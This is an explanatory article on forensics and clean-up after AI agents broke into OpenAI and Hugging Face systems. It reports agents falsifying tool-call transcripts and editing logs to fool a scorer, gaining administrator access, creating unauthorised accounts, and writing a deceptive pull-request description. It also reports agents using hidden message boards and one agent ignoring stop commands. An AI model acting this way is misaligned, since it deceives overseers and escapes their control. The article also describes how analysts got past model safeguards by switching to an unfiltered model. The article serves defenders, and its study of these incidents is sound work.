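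*When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026), an article for incident responders, warns that planted instructions can tell an agent to suppress or falsify its own records, which makes the log an "untrusted witness". The article gives no example of this happening. OpenAI's agents did falsify records in July 2026, though for a different reason.

### Falsified transcripts at OpenAI

The agents in OpenAI's hacking test were trying to fool its automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they evaluated, or about 7%. These transcripts show commands the agent didn't run, or results the commands didn't produce. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

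Agents also edited log files they could reach from inside their sandboxes. This didn't affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism. The investigators found no case of an agent changing a transcript entry after it was recorded. The separate mechanism therefore seems to have protected existing entries, but it didn't keep false ones out, because agents had interfered with some tool calls before the results were recorded.

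The 7% can't be generalized to all agents because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, where agents were sharing methods of falsification. The rest came from a search for signs of the intrusion. The true share within this sample is probably higher, since the AI model that searched the transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the board.

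Skilful falsification might also leave no evidence. The investigators think that if agents had progressed to skilful falsification, there would have been some mediocre attempts too, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it covers only the period up to 13 July, before agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems.

### A chain with one altered entry

A tamper-evident log lets others detect a changed entry, though it doesn't prevent the change. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes one for a machine that an attacker might take over and that contacts a trusted machine only occasionally. It uses a hash chain, in which the software computes each entry's digest (or hash) from the entry's text and the previous entry's digest.

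Suppose a log holds three entries about the import check, and an intruder later changes the second one to blame the developer. The digests here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original digest | Altered text | Recomputed digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent wrote the script | 7c1 | (unchanged) | 7c1 |
| 2 | Agent added the hourly job | e40 | Developer added the hourly job | 5d8 |
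| 3 | Session ended | 2b9 | (unchanged) | 91f |

What a responder can detect depends on how much the intruder rewrites:

1. If the intruder changes only the text of entry 2, its digest comes out as 5d8, but the log still lists e40.
2. If the intruder also replaces e40 with 5d8, entry 3 no longer fits, because the software used e40 to compute 2b9.
3. If the intruder recomputes entry 3 as well, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in 91f instead of 2b9.

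In the last case, only someone who had saved 2b9 where the intruder couldn't reach it could detect the change. A hash chain stored entirely on the agent's machine therefore gives weak protection against an agent that can rewrite the whole file.

Schneier and Kelsey dealt with this by adding a key that changes after every entry. The logging machine and the trusted machine start with the same secret key. After each entry, the logging machine uses its current key to compute an authentication code for the chain so far, then replaces the key with a digest of that key and erases the old one. A digest can't be reversed, so an intruder who takes over after entry 3 can't produce valid codes for altered versions of the first three entries. The trusted machine has the starting key, so it can recompute every later key and check the codes. The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted machine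 will detect the deletion when it next receives the log.

Schneier and Kelsey say that no method can protect log entries written after a takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine logs. In a 2006 message quoted by Travis H. in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". This condition matters for agents because, if the logging program runs under the same account as the agent, the agent may have had access to the key since the first entry.

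### Copies on a separate system

Schneier and Kelsey note that a machine with a fast and reliable connection can send each entry to the trusted machine as it is written. Most machines that run agents now have such a connection. The trusted machine should let the sender add entries but not change or delete them, so that an intruder who wipes the local log can't also wipe the copy. Huntress's analysts, for example, still had their own recordings after the intruders deleted the Linux machine's logs.

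Copying a record protects it only from later changes. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that agents had materially altered the messages, but they think it unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to.

### Merkle trees and public logs

A hash chain has to be checked entry by entry. Crosby and Wallach calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that proving one event belonged to a log of 80 million events could take 800 MB of data with a classic chain. Their prototype needed 3 KB because it arranged the digests in a Merkle tree.

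transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains how such a tree works. For a log with four entries:

1. The software computes a digest of each entry. Call these A, B, C and D.
2. It combines A and B into a new digest, AB, and combines C and D into CD.
3. It combines AB and CD into a single digest at the top, called the tree head.

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, A and CD. The person checking it computes B from the entry, combines A and B to get AB, then combines AB and CD. If the result matches a tree head they trust, entry 2 is in the log and nobody has changed it. They don't need to see the other entries, and doubling the size of the log adds only one digest to the proof. A similar proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

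Both proofs need a tree head that the operator can't replace. If nobody else has saved one, the operator can alter an entry and rebuild the whole tree. Crosby and Wallach therefore insist that a log is tamper-evident only if outsiders audit it often. An operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge in *RFC 9162* (2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates.

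Public software logs now use the same approach. The log for the Go programming language holds the digests of all Go modules (packages of reusable code). According to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), independent parties called witnesses monitor it continuously and can detect a change to an existing entry. Sigstore has redesigned its log of software signatures to be cheaper to run, but the announcement, *Rekor v2 GA*, listed built-in witnessing as still to come.

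These logs cover certificates and software, not agents' actions. A company could log its agents' actions the same way, keeping the entries private and giving outsiders only the tree heads.

### What a valid log can still get wrong

A tamper-evident log can show that someone changed an entry after it was written, but not that an event went unrecorded or that an entry was false from the start. If an agent had created a second scheduled job while the logger was off, every digest in the log would still be correct.

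When an agent opened the draft pull request at Hugging Face on 13 July, it described the malicious change as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". A tamper-evident log would have preserved that description, along with proof that nobody had edited it. A hash chain over OpenAI's transcripts would likewise have preserved the falsified tool calls.

A signature can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that either message is true. OpenAI's agents began signing some of their messages on 13 July, after one had accidentally impersonated another. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

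### HANSARD's design

Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD assuming that the agents under suspicion produce the record and that part of the logging system may falsify it. It combines preparation before an incident, independent recording while agents work, and limits on what investigators may conclude afterwards.

The preparation is a form of forensic readiness, which means arranging records in advance so they can serve as evidence. Before the agents start, the company signs and publishes a profile that lists the channels it will record, the known channels it won't, and how long it will keep the records. If a record is absent, an investigator can then tell whether it has gone missing or the company never planned to keep it.

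While the agents run, separate programs called witnesses record model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegated tasks. Each witness numbers its entries, chains their digests and signs them with a key in protected hardware. If tool-call entry 44 arrives right after entry 42, the system can immediately raise an alarm that entry 43 is missing.

The numbering reveals missing entries only on channels that a witness monitors. HANSARD would probably record the agent's command to create the hourly import check, but not the job's later runs, because they involve no model or tool call.

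HANSARD then grades each finding by the evidence behind it:

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the available records | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record, with proof that recorded entries are intact and none are missing | What the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that test whether the harm happens without the suspected action | What caused the harm |
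| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses under separate control | Which person or organisation was behind it |

Under these tiers, a company with no sealed recording before an incident can't get beyond E0, however well it investigates. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI or Hugging Face had a system like HANSARD, so their correct conclusion that the two incidents were one would have counted only as a hypothesis. The tiers may suit a court, but they seem too strict for everyday response, when someone has to decide today whether to disable a job.

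The replays also address what Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering, in which several interchangeable agents share a harmful act so that removing any one of them would not have prevented it. Investigators estimate how far the probability of harm falls when they remove all the agents, and when they remove each one alone. They then calculate:

ρ = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each agent alone) ÷ effect of removing all agents

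Suppose two agents were trying to create the same unauthorised account, and either would have succeeded alone. Removing both prevents the harm, an effect of 1, but removing only one has an effect of 0. Then ρ = (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, which means the group caused the harm although neither agent was essential. If instead one agent had to find a password before the other could use it, removing either would prevent the harm, so the individual effects add up to 2 and ρ = (1 − 2) ÷ 1 = −1.

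Sardianos and colleagues call HANSARD "an architecture, not a system", and they report no tests of it. They don't know what it would cost to run or how ρ behaves in realistic mixtures of the two cases. A company that runs spare agents for reliability could trigger the warning for attribution laundering. If a provider changes its model without announcing it, the replays may be meaningless, and the designers would then make no claim about causation.

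### What *Auditable Agents* tested

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports some measurements of a narrower system and grades a log's protection from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no digests link them. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that an outsider can check without relying on the system that produced the log.

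The researchers tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a level 3 record of it. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The short delay is good evidence that signed records of tool calls needn't slow an agent down much. It is weaker evidence about HANSARD, which would also record four other kinds of event and run replays.

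Aegis records which agent made a call, but only part of the chain of requests behind it. A level 3 signature also proves little if somebody has stolen the signing key, as happened with Artifactory's.

In another test, Nian and colleagues built a hidden statistical signal into each agent's output, then tried to use it to identify which agent had written each part of a shared text after the logs were gone. In groups of four to six agents, they attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. When they removed all agent identifiers, only 21–25% of attributions to agents were correct, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The signal has to be built in before an incident, and it doesn't identify which agent created a scheduled job.

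The researchers also scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems. These problems suggest that the projects' records may be unreliable, but they don't measure how well anyone could investigate an incident. The researchers made all three tools themselves and haven't fully audited a working system. Their "Auditability Card", a list of six questions for developers to answer about their agents' records, is a proposal.

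Their framework allows "undecidable" as a third answer, besides yes and no, to whether an agent broke a rule. Suppose company policy requires the developer to approve each scheduled job, but the log has no field for approvals. That log can't show whether the developer approved the import check, however many entries it has. A responder who finds no approval there should look elsewhere before concluding that nobody gave one.

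### Agreement between records

Two records support a finding more strongly than one if they are unlikely to both be wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the transcript is false about who created a job, and a 2% chance that the system log is. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.1%. If the agent could edit both, that chance could be as high as 2%, and the transcript might add almost nothing to the evidence from the log.

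Two records may also agree only because they share a source. Claude Code's transcript and telemetry both come from the harness, so a false tool result passed to the harness could appear in both. The operating system's log is better confirmation, as long as the agent didn't have administrator rights on that machine. A log on another machine, such as the database's record of issuing a token, is usually better still.

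Wijk and colleagues compared records in this way to check how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that posted each one. They concluded that they had the transcripts of the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but a record of only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing something, partly because resets of the agents' containers had erased recent entries. A message with no matching action was therefore weak evidence that anyone had tampered with a transcript.

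### When records disagree

Disagreements often have ordinary causes. The table lists common ones and details that would make an innocent explanation less likely.

| Disagreement | Possible innocent causes | More worrying if |
|---|---|---|
| The times differ | A wrong clock, different time zones or estimated times | One event is out of step while those around it match |
| The system log has a command that the transcript lacks | A script or subagent ran it, or a reset erased the entry | Only the disputed action is missing |
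| The transcript has a command that the system log lacks | The logger dropped events, or the command ran in a container or on another machine | The log has every other command from that minute |
| The results differ | The file changed between the two records, or the software cut off long output | The command could not have produced the recorded result |

A wrong clock usually shifts every event by about the same amount. If the transcript's times for the script, the scheduled job and the end of the session are all three minutes behind the system log's, a clock error is the likely explanation. An overloaded logger tends to drop unrelated events, so a log that is missing only the creation of one job deserves more attention.

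Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the times of individual actions because their transcripts gave only the approximate start and end of each run. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 tool calls to test the estimates. One falsified tool call still seemed to have happened before the message board existed. The investigators think the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the event wasn't falsification. The analysis can also introduce errors. One of the AI agents helping the investigators invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

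If the records still disagree, the one the agent couldn't change usually deserves more weight. But it may be less detailed, like a system log that names only the developer's account.

### Storage, privacy and secrets

Detailed records take up a lot of space. Many of the transcripts from OpenAI's test contained millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The full copy of the message board's storage area held about 20 million files and folders. Crosby and Wallach's prototype could handle up to 1.1 terabytes of log data a week on one processor core when other hardware did the signing.

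Companies limit these costs by deleting old records, sometimes before anyone knows about an incident. According to *When the AI lies to its own logs*, many systems usually keep relevant data for seven to thirty days. Sardianos and colleagues point out that even the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act is short compared with how long intrusions and court cases can last. They suggest keeping the digests for years and the contents for less time. Investigators could then use the digests to authenticate a surviving copy of a transcript, but not to recover a deleted one.

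A full record may also contain customers' data and employees' private messages. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this data can conflict with laws that require companies to collect as little personal data as possible, and they haven't established which privacy measures would leave a record complete enough for an audit. Two older designs partly address this. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry with a key that depends on the entry's type, so an auditor could read the entries about scheduled jobs without seeing private messages. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

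Secrets are harder to handle because each extra copy of a transcript exposes any working keys in it to more people and programs. During the OpenAI incident, an agent noticed a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it told only the other agents on the message board.

Tamper-evident logging makes it harder to remove a key that was logged by mistake, since editing an old entry changes its digest. It is better to remove secrets before the software seals the entry, although this can also remove the evidence of which key the agent used. Storing a digest of the key instead lets investigators match it to a known key without exposing the key itself. That works for long random keys, but an attacker could guess a short password and confirm the guess by computing its digest. If a working key is already in the log, the company should revoke it and leave the entry intact.

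## Deciding what to keep, remove or rebuild

A company can revoke a key that appears in a log without losing evidence, but removing many other leftovers also destroys evidence. Killing a suspicious process erases its memory, and deleting a scheduled job may destroy the only copy of its command. Responders have to choose what to save and what to remove, usually before they know where everything came from.

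### Saving evidence before removing anything

Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise responders to collect evidence first and analyse it later. They recommend starting with whatever disappears fastest, and give an example order for a typical system:

1. the processor's registers and cache
2. network tables, the list of running processes, and memory
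3. temporary files
4. the disk
5. logs and monitoring data from other systems
6. the physical setup and the layout of the network
7. archived media

In the import example, a responder would save the forgotten development server's memory before copying the script and the cron table. They could collect the database's record of issuing the token later, because nothing that happens to the developer's machine would erase it.

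Brezinski and Killalea warn against shutting a machine down before all the evidence has been collected. A shutdown erases the contents of memory, and an intruder may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy more evidence. Disconnecting the machine from the network is also risky, because some malicious programs wipe evidence when they lose their connection. Responders shouldn't trust the programs on the machine, so they should bring their own on read-only media.

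Evidence about an agent is spread more widely. The playbook by AI Investigations starts with the live session, followed by process memory, the harness's files, the model provider's logs, records at the services the agent used, and anything it published. Providers may keep logs for 30 days or less, so the playbook recommends asking them on the first day to preserve the relevant ones. It also tells responders not to ask the agent for an explanation at this stage, because the answer may be fluent but invented, and reading it may change how people remember events.

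The playbook's advice to suspend an agent before killing it follows from the same order. A suspended process stops running but keeps its memory, so responders can copy the memory and decide later whether to kill the process. They have to suspend it through the operating system, because the agent may ignore a typed stop command. In one case the playbook cites, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting despite repeated stop commands until its operator killed the process at the machine.

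SANS is better established than AI Investigations, but it only outlines the response to an agent-driven break-in. In that outline, responders cut the attacker's command channel, replace every credential, rebuild what they must and reconstruct the timeline. SANS doesn't set an order for saving evidence during these steps.

NIST's incident-response guidance recommends preparing criteria for removal in advance. One criterion is how long a measure should last, which might be hours for an emergency workaround, two weeks for a temporary one, or indefinitely for a permanent solution. Disabling the import check for two weeks while somebody looks for its owner would be a temporary measure. NIST also recommends fixing every vulnerability the intruder exploited, on every affected machine, because removing an account achieves little if the intruder can create another the same way.

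NIST tells responders to record their own actions and protect those records. This matters because responders create leftovers too. An account that one team opened to collect evidence could look like an attacker's foothold to the next team.

The advice in AI Investigations partly conflicts with NIST's. AI Investigations advises against any patches, updates or configuration clean-up in the first hours. It cites Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which it reads as prohibiting changes that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But if agents are still getting in through a known flaw, waiting to patch it gives them more time. Revoking credentials and copying the machine before patching reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

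### OpenAI's clean-up of 20 July

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders terminated six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and blocked the routes agents had used to run code on Artifactory and take over the cluster. OpenAI reimaged the worker machines it knew were compromised, replacing everything on their disks with a clean copy. It then started a full rebuild of the cluster, the managed Kubernetes environment, the database and the storage.

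These actions leave different amounts of evidence. Disabling a repository stops people from using it but can keep its contents. Terminating a pod erases its memory and usually its temporary files, and reimaging overwrites the disk. OpenAI doesn't say whether it copied the memory or the disks first. Any loss of evidence may have been small because a separate mechanism had recorded the agents' transcripts.

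OpenAI did preserve other evidence, including the old Artifactory server's storage and a copy of the main message board. It also saved the agents' files from the outside storage account before removing them from public view.

The models were evidence too. OpenAI moved the weights of the research model behind most of the attack to restricted storage. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query that model during their investigation, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The evidence was safe, but the investigators couldn't test how the model would behave under different conditions.

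Some evidence may have been lost before the clean-up began. OpenAI's timeline records that agent-created pods and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders started stopping the runs. OpenAI doesn't say who deleted them. If agents did, the six pods are only the ones that remained.

OpenAI also doesn't explain how it classified what it found. It calls the 22 accounts "model-created" but doesn't say whether it based this on a transcript, an audit log or a list of the administrators it expected to find. Such a list would have been fairly easy to check because the server was only two weeks old. The published timeline gives a creation time for just one administrator account after the July rebuild.

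The 311 repositories are less clear because OpenAI describes how they were used but not who created them. Agents may have created some of them, but the main message board was inside an ordinary cache of outside software. Disabling a repository that held both packages and messages would have interrupted legitimate work. The interruption soon mattered less because OpenAI cut research workloads off from Artifactory altogether.

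OpenAI also doesn't report how many items its responders examined and kept, or whether they removed anything legitimate. During the intrusion, agents set up load balancers that may have exposed internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says it blocked new ones but doesn't say what happened to the existing ones, or whether it replaced the 956 secrets that agents had read. It may have dealt with both without saying so, but outsiders can't use the counts to judge how complete the clean-up was.

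Even a large, well-funded response can miss things. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all workloads using that family of research models, but on 29 July the company shut down one more version that had been handling a small amount of traffic.

### Reading 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had a harder sorting problem because it didn't control the agents or hold their transcripts. Its reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. According to a passage quoted by Schneier, the main source was the agents' own logs on an outside sandbox the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of those logs while working to stop the intrusion. It matched them to commands and to records from its own servers.

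The reconstruction therefore depended on a machine that belonged to neither company. If somebody had wiped that sandbox as soon as they discovered the misuse, Hugging Face would have had only its own records.

Grouping the actions into clusters was of limited help because the average cluster contained fewer than three actions. A person who spent two minutes on each cluster would need about 209 hours, or more than five working weeks. The work was also uneven, with 7,677 of the actions (44%) taking place on 11 July, according to noze's daily totals.

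Hugging Face writes, in text reproduced by skybrian-links, that most of the actions went nowhere and that the path that succeeded was hidden among thousands of failures. A file from a failed attempt, which may be inert, can therefore look much like a file from the successful attempt, which may still give access.

Hugging Face used AI agents to build the timeline, list the exposed credentials and separate real impact from decoys. It says this took hours rather than the usual days. It hasn't published how often the agents misclassified items, and noze notes that the late-July account had no independent forensic confirmation.

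A simple search of the logs would have been even faster, but it missed the three-quarters of the stolen secrets that were encoded. A responder who relied on that search could therefore have judged a file safe when it contained encoded keys.

Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because it involved large amounts of real attack code. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and says the safeguards treated studying an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

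Wijk and colleagues had the same problem inside OpenAI, where safeguards interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters for hacking-related content. Most companies can't arrange that during an incident, so SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises them to test their models on real malicious material beforehand and to keep one they can run locally.

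SANS recommends checking a local analysis model for hidden behaviour before depending on it, and reports that Hugging Face's team hadn't yet done this. The logs can also mislead the model. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes printed text designed to fool automatic graders, and a model analysing the logs would read the same text.

### When AI agents do the sorting

Wijk and colleagues describe the drawbacks of this kind of analysis more fully than Hugging Face does. They spent roughly $400,000 in API credits, and their analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. They tried to check the results by hand, but the reports were long and hard to follow, and the underlying messages made little sense without much context. As a result, they often had to accept the agents' findings.

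Some of the errors were simple. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

A more worrying error concerned who had authorised the attacking agent's actions, a question central to judging leftovers. The analysis agent that summarised the attacking agent's draft pull request at Hugging Face didn't clearly explain that the request was malicious and its description deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the attacking agent had approval from the message board. But the board consisted of other agents, which had no right to approve anything at Hugging Face. An AI reviewer that accepts such approval could mistake an unauthorised account for one the agent had been instructed to create.

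The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers found no specific case of the model lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They think a human with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they say nobody could have done the investigation in six days without AI.

The two companies' experiences are compatible. The analysis agents did worse at deciding whether an agent had permission, which takes judgement, than at decoding a payload or matching a command to a log entry, where a person can check the result.

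Spot checks give only limited protection when footholds are rare. Suppose an AI system clears 5,000 leftovers and a person examines 100 of them at random, finding no footholds. Even if 150 of the cleared items (3%) were footholds, this check would still find none of them about 5% of the time.

### Why most alarms can be false

A good detector can still raise mostly false alarms if malicious items are rare enough. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson illustrates this with a hypothetical system that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so 20 records in a million are malicious, a base rate of 0.00002.

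The share of alarms that are real follows from Bayes' rule:

share = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the proportion of malicious records that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of harmless ones that do. The table applies the formula to a detector that catches every malicious record.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
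|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 67% |

Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in a thousand, 98% of its alarms would be false because intrusions are so rare. Only a lower false-alarm rate or a higher share of intrusions among the records it checks would reduce that percentage. Most of the alerts in the NoDoze study were also false.

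Axelsson's base rate describes routine monitoring. After an incident, the base rate depends on where responders look. Suppose a test for leftovers catches 90% of footholds and wrongly flags 5% of harmless items. The table uses invented numbers for two places where a company might apply this test.

| | Machines across the company | One breached server |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless leftovers | 990 | 70 |
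| Footholds | 10 | 30 |
| Footholds that the test flags | 9 | 27 |
| Harmless items that it flags | About 50 | 3 or 4 |
| Share of flagged items that are footholds | 15% | 89% |
| Footholds among the items it clears | 1 in about 940 | 3 in about 70 |

Most items the test flags across the company are harmless, so somebody has to check them before deleting them. The test is just as accurate on the breached server, but nearly all the items it flags there are malicious, and an item it clears is much less trustworthy than one cleared elsewhere.

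Real base rates can be more extreme. Wijk and colleagues, working with an OpenAI researcher, examined about 18.8 million entries in the Artifactory cache that weren't messages. They estimate that less than 5% looked like ordinary package downloads and more than 90% came from agents cheating on hacking tasks. Deleting everything from such a cache would lead to far fewer mistakes than keeping whatever looked normal.

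### Sort the leftovers or rebuild everything

SANS argues that companies should be able to rebuild fast enough that "rebuilding can beat investigating", because an automated attack sometimes requires it. The Hugging Face incident supports this. OpenAI reports that agents went from running code in one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Nobody could have reviewed thousands of groups of related activity by hand in that time.

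Rebuilding can also remove items that nobody understands. Many companies keep a written description of their servers that software can use to create new ones. Anything missing from the description disappears in a rebuild, including footholds that nobody found. If responders instead sort leftovers on a running machine, any foothold they don't recognise stays. Mistakes in a rebuild, such as a useful job that stops running, are also easier to notice.

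NIST goes further, saying that responders may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system if the intruder is highly sophisticated and they don't know all the methods used. SANS has an interest in the argument because it sells training in these skills, but NIST has no such interest.

The main objection to rebuilding first is that it can destroy evidence. In 2002, Brezinski and Killalea called reinstalling a system the "easy option" and worried that it was getting easier while archiving evidence was not. A company that rebuilds first may never learn how the intruder got in, and may put the same flaw back into service. The developer whose Linux machine Huntress investigated appears to have done this.

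Responders can avoid losing much of the evidence by copying the disks and memory before rebuilding a machine. Copying takes time, though, and memory has to be copied while the machine is still running. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised nodes and still produced a detailed timeline of the incident, partly because the most useful logs were on someone else's system.

A rebuild cleans only the systems that a company controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept data and tools in public datasets, an outside storage account and another company's sandbox, and Hugging Face had to contact the sandbox's host to get them locked out. The agents also lost machines routinely, because their environments were short-lived. Each new environment started from scratch, and Hugging Face saw the agents rebuild their tools, recover their channels and continue. Stolen credentials can still work after a rebuild.

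OpenAI's first rebuild of Artifactory shows these limits most clearly. The new server started with an empty cache, which erased the agents' old message board, but within three days agents had regained internet access and started a new board. OpenAI says that the research model had been trained while agents were using the earlier board, and that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Rebuilding the server didn't change what the model had learned. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives.

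Responders who rebuild a system still have to tell harmless items from malicious ones, because an intruder may have altered any of the data, settings, images or secrets they copy into the new system. Malicious code in the files that define the server would return with every rebuild. Responders have fewer items to judge, because they consider only what the company needs, but copying a malicious one gives the intruder a foothold in a system that everyone believes is clean.

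The case for rebuilding is strongest where responders know that an intruder had wide control, because even leftovers that pass inspection may still be malicious. The case is weaker for machines with no sign of a break-in, since almost every leftover there is harmless and a rebuild would mostly destroy useful work. Both companies made a similar distinction and rebuilt only part of their systems. This approach depends on how well responders can identify which machines were compromised.

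Rebuilding the developer's machine would remove the hourly import check along with any footholds. The developer would notice within a day or so that the results had stopped, and could ask the agent to set the check up again. But the database would still accept the old token until it expired or somebody revoked it.
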